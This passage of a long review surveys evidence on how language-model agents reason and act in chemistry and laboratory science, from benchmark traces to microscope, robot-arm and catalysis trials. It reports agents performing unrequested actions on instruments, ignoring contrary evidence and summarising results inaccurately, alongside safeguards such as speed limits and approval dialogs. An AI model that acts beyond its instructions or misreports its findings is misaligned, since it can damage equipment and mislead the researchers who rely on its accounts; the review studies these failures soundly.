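Even a perfect annotation describes only what the agent wrote. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares a model's written reasoning to the grunts a fitness trainer hears over the phone, which a client can fake without doing any crunches. Science News also reports his point that models can write correct intermediate steps and a wrong answer, or wrong steps and a correct answer. In Corral, an agent may mention a spectrum that did not influence its answer, or use one that it never mentions.

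Changing the evidence tests how an agent uses it more directly than reading the trace does. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran agents on 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. They then edited the data files so that the evidence for the right answer disappeared or pointed to a different answer, and ran the same agents again. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, which are much newer than those in Corral.

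The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and followed it when it was reversed. By that standard, the score was 41%. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 had been deleted from the data but still named it as the answer because it was "the only option left". Prior knowledge seems to have been one cause of these failures. When the researchers hid the gene names in ten tasks, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

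Zhang and Li also prove that no method of scoring a single run can determine how an agent would respond to different data. Two agents can produce the same trace on the original data and respond differently when the data change, so a grader who sees only that trace has to give both the same score. This limit also applies to Corral's graphs. A laboratory could test this by giving an agent the spectra of a different isomer and checking whether its answer changes.

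### Right answers by other routes

A chemist who recognises a familiar spectrum at a glance can identify it correctly without writing down competing hypotheses, and the same may be true of an agent. Corral offers some support for this view. Claude solved all of the surface-construction tasks, even though the broken reasoning patterns appeared in every domain. Ríos-García and colleagues reply that if an agent gets the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on a new problem. Their concern is reasonable when no expert checks the work, but Corral cannot show how much the reasoning process matters because it does not establish what the agent should have concluded from each piece of evidence.

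Gogleva and colleagues could measure this because they built the systems their agents studied. Each was a simulated organism with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three visible traits. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, had made the traits abnormal. The agent could raise, lower or block any gene and observe the effect. It then had to name the fault and propose a change that would return the traits to normal.

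Claude Opus 4.6 restored the traits in all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. This is possible because a change further along the network can compensate for a fault without removing it. The wrong diagnosis does no harm if the only goal is to restore the traits. Similarly, if an agent improves a reaction's yield but explains the improvement incorrectly, the error is harmless until someone applies the explanation to another reaction.

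When agents missed the right diagnosis, they had usually collected evidence that could have helped them find it. On organisms where experiments could distinguish the true fault from the alternatives, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. One agent tested the gene it suspected in three ways, and all three results pointed to the true fault instead. It ran 14 more experiments and still blamed the gene it had suspected. Agents also chose experiments that could distinguish the true fault only slightly more often than random selection would (24.1% of experiments, compared with 19.2%).

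The team then gave seven models the record of a finished investigation and varied how much help came with it:

| What the model received with the record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The two competing causes and the result each one predicts | 88–100% |
| The two competing causes only | 51–74% |
| Neither | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly if they knew what each explanation predicted, but they had trouble working out those predictions. The equivalent task in chemistry would be predicting the spectrum of each candidate structure, which models have also done badly on written tests. Software that simulates spectra can supply the predictions, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, since Claude submitted the isopropyl ester despite having a simulated spectrum of it.

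Models also draw conclusions from results too weak to support them. When two explanations predicted values that differed by less than the measurement noise, the correct answer was that the result could not distinguish between them. The models gave that answer in only 30% to 53% of cases, and otherwise usually picked the explanation whose prediction was closer to the measured value.

Agents correctly identified the causal gene 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered its activity, compared with 4% when they had done only one. Gogleva and colleagues note that testing both directions may not have caused the higher accuracy, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly. Still, the difference suggests that an agent's process is connected to its accuracy when the model has not memorized the answer.

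### Newer models

By late 2026 the three models tested in Corral were old, and there seems to be no published rerun with newer ones. In May 2026, the *Corral* site, run by LamaLab, which developed the framework, offered the software and a viewer for annotated traces but no results for later models. GPT-OSS-120B, which Corral tested, reasons before it answers, so Science News was not quite right that the benchmark had yet to be tried with reasoning models. However, the model's formatting errors make it a poor representative of them.

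Other tests suggest that newer models handle evidence better, though unevenly. *DISCERN* (2026) scores several aspects of scientific work from 0 to 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 79 and Claude Opus 5 scored 86 for recognising problems in an analysis, while GPT-4.1, which is closer in age to Corral's models, scored 31. But for judging clean data, GPT-6 Astra scored only 42 and Claude Opus 5 scored 71.

Models with similar abilities can also have different weaknesses. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents investigated simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 45% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 64%. In eight of Opus 4.7's failed runs, the main problem was that it measured what its favoured hypothesis predicted instead of designing experiments to distinguish that hypothesis from its rivals. This was the main problem in only one of GPT-5.5's failed runs. GPT-5.5's failures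 seemed to come more from holding on to familiar physics. A laboratory that changes models may therefore need to look for different mistakes.

Agents also still accept results too easily. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a manual review of 64 submissions by nine agents working on open research problems. Agents often treated a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. The review describes this behaviour as recurring but gives no rate to compare with Corral's. Corral's percentages should therefore not be applied to current agents, but the kinds of failure it describes still occur.

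### Making agents record their beliefs

If a chemist cannot tell from a trace which evidence changed an agent's conclusion, one remedy is to make the agent record it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which adds a register of hypotheses to an agent's scaffold. For each hypothesis, the agent enters a statement, an observable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence and giving a reason. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if its probability is at most 0.2. The agent can also shelve a hypothesis if it gives a reason, but nobody can delete an entry.

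This lets a reviewer check how much weight the agent gave to its evidence. In one published example, the agent lowered the probability of a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single result. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The reviewer can then judge whether the result justifies that ratio. The protocol does not calculate probabilities, so the agent could enter a figure that the evidence does not justify.

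Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three problems in materials science. In each, the agent had to find which crystal structures a fast approximate model of atomic forces favours in a family of compounds, and explain the pattern. On one problem, they ran GPT-5.5 three times with the protocol and three times in a scaffold that plans, acts and replans. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. With the protocol, the agent followed evidence with a belief update 78% of the time.

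The comparison shows that the agent used the protocol, but not that it reasoned better. The planning agent scored zero partly because the design gave it no register in which to record a belief. The study did not measure whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions. The agents checked their final rules by predicting the structures of new compounds, but the answers came from the same approximate model, and the study did not compare their results on this check with the planning agent's.

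The belief changes are more encouraging. The agent moved some hypotheses from likely to unlikely or the other way, and it refuted one textbook explanation to which it had first given a probability of 0.50. But it never overturned a hypothesis that it had first rated above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough.

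Weaker models benefited less from the protocol. GPT-5.5 proposed about 15 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while GPT-5.4-mini proposed about seven and left 36% unsettled. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis, so a reviewer can see at once that it ignored evidence.

The protocol's main weakness is that the agent certifies its own evidence. Before a calculation can change a probability, the agent has to declare that the setup was adequate and the result valid. An agent that does not notice a badly configured simulation will certify it, and the register will contain well-documented reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing this self-assessment with automatic checks or a separate auditing agent, but they tested neither.

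## Trials with real instruments and laboratory robots

Real instruments add difficulties that software tests leave out, such as noisy measurements and equipment that can't be reset at will. Few groups have systematically tested agents on laboratory equipment. Results ranged from a trial in which experts judged 3.3% of the attempts usable to one in which chemists agreed with all of the agent's main conclusions.

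### Operating a microscope

In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks on a real microscope. An atomic force microscope moves a very fine tip, mounted on a flexible arm called a cantilever, across a surface. The bending of the arm is used to map the surface's height and friction. The tasks ranged from basic ones, such as changing one scan setting, to advanced ones, such as capturing an image and calculating the surface's roughness.

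The agent, AILA, has a planner that passes each request to one of two other agents. One looks up commands in the microscope's documentation and runs Python code to control it, and the other analyses the images. If the code fails, the agent receives the error message and can retry up to 20 times. Researchers checked the logs and the state of the microscope by hand and used separate software to verify the friction and roughness values.

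Four models attempted every task three times:

| Model | Trials with an error | Most common errors (share of all trials) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code (22%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | Passing the task to the wrong agent (28%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | Faulty code (32%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | Faulty code (32%), wrong agent (27%) |

GPT-4o's reported success rate was 65%, although 71% of its trials had no error. One passage in the paper attributes the gap to counting a task as successful only if all three trials succeed. By that definition, GPT-4o was fairly consistent across trials, because an agent with a 71% chance of success on every task would succeed in all three trials only 36% of the time. Mandal and colleagues had set the models to choose the most likely next word, which makes repeated runs more alike. But another passage defines the success rate as an average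 score with half marks for partly correct answers, so the comparison is uncertain.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on written tests of materials science, but it did much worse than GPT-4o at operating the microscope. More than half of its errors came from passing a task to the wrong agent, which can happen only because AILA divides the work among agents. The team still attributes the weakness to the model rather than to AILA, because Claude did about as badly when they connected it to the microscope through different software.

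They also conclude that several agents work better than one. On ten of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 70% with AILA's usual arrangement of several agents and 58% when a single agent had all the tools. Each task was run three times, so the difference is about four trials out of 30 and could easily be chance.

The wording of the instructions also affected the results. The team gave GPT-4o five versions of the prompt for one difficult task, measuring friction at six settings of the force between tip and surface. The versions differed in length, detail, whether they split the task into steps, and whether they included the phrases "NEED HELP" and "FINAL ANSWER", which AILA uses to pass on a task or end it. GPT-4o completed only part of the task with some versions and all of it with others, and more detailed prompts made it more reliable. This was one task with one model, but it means that a laboratory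 that words its requests differently may not get the published success rate.

AILA also completed five longer demonstrations. In one, it tuned the microscope's feedback controls over 45 scans until the forward and backward passes of the tip gave similar images. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the first scans scored between 0.39 and 0.77, and the score rose to 0.82. A conventional search algorithm chose the settings, so the demonstration is mostly evidence that the agent could call a suitable tool.

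All four models date from 2024, so these success rates are a poor guide to current agents. In Corral, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all of the easiest microscope tasks but still failed every task of the two hardest kinds.

### Actions nobody requested

GPT-4o failed 17 of its 300 trials (5.7%) because it did not keep to its instructions. In one trial, it was asked only to change the cantilever but also moved the tip, which could have damaged it. In another, it was asked to capture an image and calculate friction but performed extra operations as well. Other models did similar things. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models may have acted on remembered patterns instead of the request.

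The final result was sometimes correct despite the extra actions, so a test that graded only answers would have counted these runs as successes. A chemist who checks only the result would also miss the extra actions.

As AILA's main protection, the team removed sensitive operations, such as factory calibration and laser alignment, from the documentation that the agent could search. They also told the models to use only the commands in that documentation. This makes a forbidden command harder to write but does not block one that the model learned in training. The team considered having a person review risky actions but decided against it because waiting for approval would slow the system down.

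Other groups check the model's commands before they reach the hardware. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LabApprentice*, send every movement of a robot arm through a program that rejects movements faster than 30 degrees per second or outside the limits of the joints, but never rejects a command to stop. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, built software that shows the researcher a dialog box before an agent changes anything on a live instrument. The software also scans the agent's code for dangerous patterns, though they have not tested the scanner against deliberate attempts to evade it. The researcher can set the software to approve everything automatically.

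A speed limit works whatever the model does, unlike a dialog box, which someone has to read. Neither safeguard would detect the wrong reagent in a vessel, and neither would the operational checks in Liu and colleagues' chromatography system.

### Collecting data and interpreting it

GPT-4o was much better at controlling the microscope than at working with its measurements. It succeeded on 88% of AFMBench tasks that needed only the documentation, 57% of those that needed only a calculation and 33% of those that needed only image analysis. It succeeded on 23% of tasks that combined documentation with analysis. The 33% figure is especially rough because only 14 tasks were purely about analysis.

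Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. They built 37 tasks from real experiments in condensed-matter physics, which studies the electrical, magnetic and other properties of solids. In one, the agent had to scan a chromium oxide surface and find nine terraces separated by steps about 0.45 nanometres high. The instruments were virtual, so when an agent chose a setting, software returned a value interpolated from data researchers had recorded earlier. The study therefore covers the sequence of work at an instrument, from finding the controls to fitting the data, but not the operation of live hardware.

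Ten combinations of model and commercial coding agent ran each task five times, for 1,850 runs. A language model graded each run from 0 to 4 against a list of criteria. The average grade was 1.89, and the best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 2.22. The combinations met 70% to 83% of the criteria for measurement, such as setting up a sweep and collecting the data, but only 28% to 46% of the criteria for analysis, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right quantity. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the missing elements.

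To find out why analysis went so badly, the team gave nine of the combinations clean data files and no instruments. Their analysis scores rose by 26 percentage points on average, which closed about two thirds of the gap, so the agents evidently had much of the physics knowledge they had failed to apply earlier. Opus 4.6 went from 46% to 79%, and GPT-5.3-Codex at its highest setting went from 44% to 81%.

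This experiment both removed the long record of tool calls that builds up during a measurement session and replaced the data each agent had collected with a good dataset. The agents could have improved because they were less distracted or because they no longer relied on their own poor choices about what to measure. A laboratory could separate these explanations by giving the data from an agent's own session to another agent that hadn't seen the rest of the session.

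The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a model graded the runs, and its grades haven't been broadly compared with those of human graders. A second model regraded 207 runs and mostly agreed with the first. The measurement scores are also probably higher than they would be on live equipment, because the virtual instruments mostly had no drift and an agent lost nothing by measuring slowly.

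When no expert checks the work, weak analysis is the worse of the two problems. It is obvious when a sweep fails to start, but a fit to the wrong part of a curve still gives a number with the right units and a plausible size. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend using current agents to run measurements while people interpret the results.

### A chromatography campaign within approved limits

The dye experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict that advice, because their agent interpreted real data and chemists agreed with its interpretation. The plate held six oxidant systems, each at four doses, and four control wells. The agent obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. It flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures and excluded a third well from its product measurements because the instrument had drawn up the sample badly. Chemists confirmed these judgments,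 but the judgments concerned liquid handling, so the experiment does not show whether the agent could recognise a failed reaction.

Potassium permanganate worked best, with a yield of about 30% at four equivalents (four molecules of oxidant for each molecule of starting material). The best wells of the next three oxidants gave 7% to 8% as much dye as that well, and those of the last two gave about 1% or less. Each measurement had an uncertainty of about 13% of its value, which was too large to rank the middle three against each other. The agent correctly put permanganate first, those three together in the middle, and the other two last.

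The team also measured the peaks with the instrument maker's own software, which gave similar results overall. This was a useful check on the agent's arithmetic, but both methods detected the dye in only nine of the 24 reaction wells, and because they used the same recordings, comparing them could not reveal a badly prepared well.

As the permanganate dose rose from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 4 equivalents, the agent measured the dye at 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the best value. The maker's software also gave 27% at 2 equivalents. The dip could be real chemistry or a pipetting mistake. A chemist would repeat the reaction to find out, because each condition had only one well and matching readings of that well cannot distinguish the two explanations.

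The agent did respond well to one piece of contrary evidence. In the weakest wells, the proportions of carbon isotopes did not fit the dye, which has 14 carbon atoms. The agent concluded that an impurity was leaving the column at the same time as the dye and reported its values for those wells as upper limits. Agents in Corral often did not use this kind of evidence.

Because the researcher had asked for every well to be measured, the campaign could not test how well the agent chose among them. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards by replaying the stored data. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 picked a well, and a simulated instrument returned the recording for that well. They ran 23 such campaigns with limits of 1 to 28 injections:

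| Injection limit | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance with random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 or more | 14 of 14 | 29% at 8 injections |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours of instrument time.

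However, random order is a weak baseline. A chemist who measured the highest dose of each oxidant first would have needed at most six injections to find the best well. That rule looks good partly in hindsight, since the best dose could have been a lower one, but it shows how much the plate's orderly layout helps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed schedules and standard optimisation methods could also use the layout, but they did not compare the agent with any.

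The agent also searched differently when it had plenty of injections. In the only campaign with a limit of 28, it tested the plate's wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st injection. A generous limit may therefore slow the search for the best well, although one campaign is not enough to be sure.

The evidence covers one reaction, one instrument and one hand-prepared plate. Even for this plate, 14 successes in 14 replays are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

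### Planning for a robotic laboratory

An agent that controls robots has to specify every vessel and volume, whereas people prepared these in the dye experiment. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory*. They gave agents access to 45 workstations, which the agents could call as skills, and ran 4,608 trials. Experts judged the workflow executable in 3.3% of trials overall, and in 28.1% for the best system.

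Xu and colleagues report that the agents dispatched only 607 protocols, which helps to explain the low figure. The experts judged 24.9% of those executable, or about 151 protocols, which matches 3.3% of all the trials. Apparently, the agents sent no protocol to the laboratory in about 4,000 trials, or 87%.

When a trial produces no protocol, the failure is easy to notice. The roughly 456 protocols that the agents dispatched and the experts rejected are more worrying, because the agents had treated them as ready to run. If a laboratory had accepted every protocol the agents dispatched, without expert review, three out of four would have been unusable.

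Xu and colleagues report that agents planning laboratory work have trouble with vessels, volumes and safety, all of which depend on the equipment as well as the chemistry. A plan could name the right reagents and temperature and still fail because it puts 30 millilitres into a 20-millilitre vial, or because the dispenser fills a vessel that can't be used in the heater. In the second case, the dispensing step can look correct on its own but make the heating step impossible.

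Feedback from experiments did not solve the problem, because the agents made only local changes in response. Such changes are enough to fix a local fault, such as the function name that Coscientist corrected after reading the documentation. But adjusting a quantity in the fifth step does not fix a plan that depends on an unsuitable vessel from the beginning.

### Checking each step on the bench

Xu and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame had much more success with a robot arm on a single bench. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs for the arm and saved the useful ones for later runs. It learned four basic tasks: pouring a set mass of water, heating a beaker, dividing water between two dishes, and calibrating cells that measure electrical conductivity. In a fifth task, it combined these skills to make and measure a conductive gel.

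After each step, the agent had to record what it believed had happened, then check this against a balance, a camera or the hot plate's display. This caught mistakes while the agent could still correct them. While making the gel, for example, the agent believed the gripper was holding a lid, but the camera showed the lid on the bench. The agent picked it up again and continued.

The readings also helped the agent improve. When it divided water between the dishes, about 0.8 grams more arrived after each pour had stopped. Each of the first three runs missed at least one target. The agent then saved a rule to stop pouring earlier, and the next two runs hit the target in both dishes.

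In the main series, the agent met every criterion in 11 of 14 runs, and the three exceptions were those early attempts at dividing water. In four comparison runs without any saved programs, it met every criterion only twice, and the operator stopped one of the other two runs after the agent cracked a mould. Each of these conditions was tried only once. An operator stood by throughout to refill vessels, change cables and answer the agent's requests.

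The gel run took 3 hours and 39 minutes, not counting waits for the operator, and met all eight of its criteria. These included the mass of each ingredient and whether the agent obtained a conductivity for each gel, but they did not establish that the gels were good. The two gels came from the same mixture, yet one was 58% more conductive than the other (1.12 and 0.71 siemens per metre). A gel that the researchers made by hand matched the lower value. Both values lie within the published range for similar gels, but that range is so wide (0.01 to 2.2) that almost any working gel would fall inside it.

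### Why the results differ so much

The trials asked agents to make very different decisions:

| Trial | What the agent decided | What people had fixed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic laboratory | A complete workflow across 45 workstations | The skills of each workstation | Experts judged the workflow executable |
| Microscope | Code for one request, sometimes with analysis | The documented commands | Correct settings, images and values |
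| Virtual instruments | Measurements and their analysis | The instruments and their permitted ranges | The share of criteria met, as judged by a model |
| Robot arm | Programs for five known tasks | The bench, the goals and the speed limits | Masses, temperatures and completed measurements |
| Chromatography | The order of injections and the meaning of the data | The plate, the method and the permitted wells | Agreement with chemists and with other software |

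Differences in task breadth account for much of the range in results. At any point in the dye campaign, the agent had at most 28 wells to choose from, and it could measure the rest later. By contrast, there are about 185 million ways to choose a sequence of five workstations from 45, even before choosing volumes. Zhu and Cai note that a laboratory can be highly integrated but mechanically narrow. The chromatography system fits that description, since its software records and checks every request but the agent can only inject samples.

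Errors also build up over long workflows. If steps failed independently, a 20-step workflow would be right 3% of the time at 84% reliability per step and 29% of the time at 94%. Those two success rates are close to the average and best results in the robotic laboratory. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the best system need not have been much better than the average one at individual steps. The dye campaign avoided most of this build-up because each injection was separate. Two failed transfers made two wells unusable but did not affect the other 26.

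People had prepared the plate in advance, so the agent could not choose the wrong vessel or overfill it. Agents in robotic laboratories struggle to avoid these errors. The two results are compatible, because an agent could interpret a chromatogram as well as a chemist and still be unable to write a protocol that a robot can run.

Results also vary because the studies define success differently. In the robotic laboratory, a workflow with 19 good steps and one impossible step counts as a failure. In *Crucible*, where graders gave partial credit for each part of a protocol, the best model averaged 0.72. The choice of tasks also affects scores. When Cai and colleagues automatically generated 47 more tasks from published papers, the average score of the same nine agents rose from 1.88 to 3.07 out of 4, probably because the new questions were narrower.

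The amount of evidence also differs. The 3.3% figure comes from thousands of trials, while the agreement with chemists comes from a single campaign and is not a success rate. By the calculation that gave 19% for the replays, one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Some studies also used older models than others, which may explain some of the remaining differences.

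A fairer comparison would widen the task while keeping the agent and the instrument the same. Liu and colleagues plan a similar trial, in which the agent would choose the next reaction and a person or robot would prepare it. The agent's mistakes would then carry over from one experiment to the next, and an operational check would no longer be enough, because a freely chosen mixture, unlike a permitted injection, may be harmful.

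## Comparisons with chemists in choosing the next experiment

In the dye experiment, Liu and colleagues compared their agent's choices with a random order. *Crucible* also scored its optimisation tasks against random search. But without an agent, a laboratory would have a chemist or a standard algorithm choose its experiments, and a few studies have compared agents with one or the other.

### Bayesian optimisation

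Closed-loop optimisation means choosing each experiment from the results of earlier ones in order to improve a measured quantity, such as a yield. The usual algorithm is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and assumes that similar conditions give similar results. For every untested condition x, the statistical model predicts a value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is larger for conditions unlike any tested so far. One simple rule is to test the condition with the highest

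μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ determines how much the algorithm favours unfamiliar conditions. Suppose one condition has a predicted yield of 60% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has a predicted yield of 55% with an uncertainty of 10. If κ is 1, they score 62 and 65, so the algorithm tests the second condition although its predicted yield is lower. If κ is 0, it always picks the highest prediction and may never find a better region.

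The method can save a lot of work. The University of Liverpool describes a search that found effective iridium-free catalysts after testing 107 of 4,500 possible combinations.

Bayesian optimisation uses no chemical knowledge beyond the numbers it is given. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an earlier robotic search for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light. Three of the ten ingredients were dyes, and all three made the mixture worse. The algorithm learned to avoid each one but could not infer that dyes in general were harmful. With a hundred dyes, it would have had to consider each one separately.

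### Suggestions from a language model

A language model can supply general rules of this kind. BORA, a hybrid system that Cissé and colleagues developed at Liverpool, can choose experiments in three ways. Bayesian optimisation makes the choice alone, the language model picks from the algorithm's candidates, or the language model proposes experiments based on its own hypotheses. BORA uses the third option when progress stalls and the statistical model's predictions are very uncertain.

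The team tested BORA on a simulation of the ten-ingredient hydrogen problem, which let them repeat each search 20 times. Every search had 150 experiments in batches of ten, and in BORA the language model guided the first 50. The highest possible rate was 28.4 micromoles of hydrogen per hour.

| Optimiser | Average best rate after 25 experiments | Average best rate after 150 experiments | Searches that found the maximum |
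|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0 of 20 |
| BORA with o4-mini | 7.5 | 20.2 | 1 of 20 |
| BORA with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.3 | 20.7 | 2 of 20 |
| BORA with GPT-5 mini | 12.5 | 21.5 | 0 of 20 |
| BORA with GPT-5 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 9 of 20 |
| BORA with o3 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 4 of 20 |

The language models helped most at the start. Most of the possible mixtures produce almost no hydrogen, and Bayesian optimisation alone began by testing 50 random mixtures, almost always without finding a good one. Bayesian optimisation alone is therefore a fairly weak baseline, since a chemist could have suggested better starting points. A version of the algorithm designed for problems with many variables did better, but worse than the hybrids.

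Some of the early lead came from the literature. In some searches, the language model found the group's own earlier paper on this reaction and inferred that it should avoid dyes and surfactants and add bases. Looking up earlier work is sensible, but a new reaction may have no such paper. The paper's finer details also sometimes led the models to a lower best rate after 150 experiments.

Other searches failed for simpler reasons. One with Gemini 2.5 Flash ended at 9.25 micromoles per hour because the model failed to write its starting points in the correct format, although its log contained a reasonable strategy. When Cissé and colleagues deliberately gave the models misleading prompts, the models recovered in some cases but not all.

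Language models without Bayesian optimisation sometimes matched or outperformed the hybrids. They did best when they chose one experiment at a time. Working this way is more practical for a model than for a chemist, who can't stay beside a robot all night to choose each experiment.

A language model could do well in such a search from prior knowledge, without learning from the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* by shuffling the results, so that the agents received the wrong outcome for each experiment. The agents did just as well with shuffled results as with true ones, and classical methods consistently beat them. The agents used open models on genetic and molecular-property problems, so the finding may not apply to the stronger models in BORA. A laboratory could easily run the same test on old data before trusting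 an agent to learn from new results.

### GPT-5.1 against four chemists

The Liverpool group also compared a language model with chemists, using a real robot. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a mixture that produces hydrogen quickly under simulated sunlight. Each vial could contain up to ten of 25 ingredients, including four organic light absorbers, 12 inorganic powders, a platinum salt and several surfactants. A mobile robot carried the vials between stations that filled, sealed, illuminated and analysed them. GPT-5.1, at its medium reasoning setting, chose the mixtures in batches of 16. It had ten files of background material, a search tool and a code interpreter.

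GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches, or 368 experiments. Starting from those results, the chemists and the model each had ten more batches (160 experiments) to find the best mixture. The chemists were four of the study's authors, including Andrew Cooper, academic director of Liverpool's Materials Innovation Factory. They logged about 35 person-hours of planning and discussion over 19 days.

After the sixth of its ten batches, the model confused the best recipe from an earlier phase with the current best, which used two and a half times as much platinum solution. The mistake affected the remaining four batches. The researchers reran those batches with a new prompt, but the confusion returned in two of them. They also started and monitored a separate run of ten batches. The analysis failed in four of these, and they restarted each one.

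The highest single measurement in a search is often partly luck, so the team remade each winning recipe 15 times:

| Search | Different recipes tried | Average rate of the best recipe (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, last four batches rerun | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, monitored run | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The best recipe from the 60-minute experiments at the start of the campaign averaged 93 micromoles per hour over five repeats. The chemists improved on it by about 33 micromoles per hour, and GPT-5.1 by about 24 and 10.

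### How the chemists found a better recipe

The chemists reached their winning recipe by building on a discovery by GPT-5.1, which had found that a surfactant called SDS greatly improved mixtures containing one of the four organic light absorbers. The chemists took the obvious next step of testing SDS with the other three and found that one of them worked better. They then gradually raised the amount of platinum solution to at least three times the original, and used their entire last batch to retest the three best recipes.

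GPT-5.1 was unlikely to propose the combination that the chemists tested. Yeow and colleagues restarted it 20 times from the point where the competition began, and each time it proposed a batch of 16 recipes. Of the 320 recipes, 194 combined SDS, platinum and the electron donor ascorbic acid with the absorber it already favoured, and only two combined them with the absorber that the chemists chose.

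These restarts also show that GPT-5.1 learned from its results, unlike the agents that Gupta and colleagues tested. When the team restarted it 20 times at the beginning of the campaign, only two of 320 proposals used the combination that later dominated. GPT-5.1 found a good recipe by learning from the data, but then explored too little around that recipe.

A basic chemistry mistake probably also held the model back. When it calculated how much platinum to add, it treated the platinum salt as pure platinum, although the salt is only about 40% platinum by mass, so it added less than it intended. The team found the same error in most of the restarts in which the model attempted this calculation, so a majority vote would not have removed it. Every mixture still produced a valid measurement, so nothing in the data revealed the mistake.

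The log contains other silent errors. One batch duplicated the previous one, which wasted 16 experiments. Halving the amount of SDS in GPT-5.1's best recipe cut hydrogen production almost in half, but in another summary the model described the region around that recipe as a "relatively flat optimum plateau". It took four more batches to identify this effect.

### Whether the title follows

The chemists' recipe beat GPT-5.1's better recipe by 9 micromoles per hour, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 19, so the two could be equally good. The chemists' lead over the recipe from the monitored run is clear, with an interval of about 14 to 32.

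Remaking the recipes shows how good they are, but not how reliably the chemists or GPT-5.1 would find similar ones. The two recipes from GPT-5.1 differed by 14 micromoles per hour, more than the gap between its better recipe and the chemists'. The chemists' recipe came from one campaign by one team, and another team might have done worse than either GPT-5.1 recipe. The 20 restarts show that the batches the robot ran were typical for GPT-5.1, but not how much the final results of complete campaigns would vary, because each restart produced only one batch of proposals.

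The chemists could also see that SDS changed the appearance of the mixtures, while the model received only numbers. Because of this, the team tried two similar surfactants in separate experiments. One of them raised the rate of the earlier recipe from 93 to 108, which is higher than GPT-5.1 achieved in the monitored run. The model could not have tried that surfactant because it was not among its 25 ingredients. But the chemists began with the model's discovery about SDS, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it.

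The evidence supports the title better as a statement about supervision. GPT-5.1 could not complete its campaigns properly without people to restart it, and it could not detect a problem with the instrument. In the early batches, the best mixtures produced so much hydrogen that they saturated the detector, which then gave readings that were too low. The saturation appeared as a split peak in the raw data, but the model received only the peak areas. It would have kept comparing the best recipes using readings that could no longer distinguish them. Having people available did not guarantee a quick response, since the first split peak appeared in the ninth batch and the researchers shortened the illumination time only after the twentieth.

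Some of these failures may be easy to fix. Yeow and colleagues attribute the memory failures to the limited amount of text the model could process at once and to a code interpreter that did not run properly. A better scaffold could keep a reliable table of results, and newer models may make fewer chemical mistakes. The model also chose experiments in batches of 16, whereas language models in the BORA study did best choosing one at a time. Neither the chemists nor GPT-5.1 competed against Bayesian optimisation, a standard algorithm that might have beaten both from the same starting data.

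A poor choice in this kind of search does limited harm to a laboratory that leaves an agent unchecked. GPT-5.1's recipe does produce about 117 micromoles per hour, and the laboratory can confirm this by repeating it. The laboratory loses experiments and may never learn that a better recipe existed. The model's explanations are riskier to use, because someone could apply a false claim about a flat plateau or a platinum loading to the next project without testing it.

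### Recorded decisions in drug discovery

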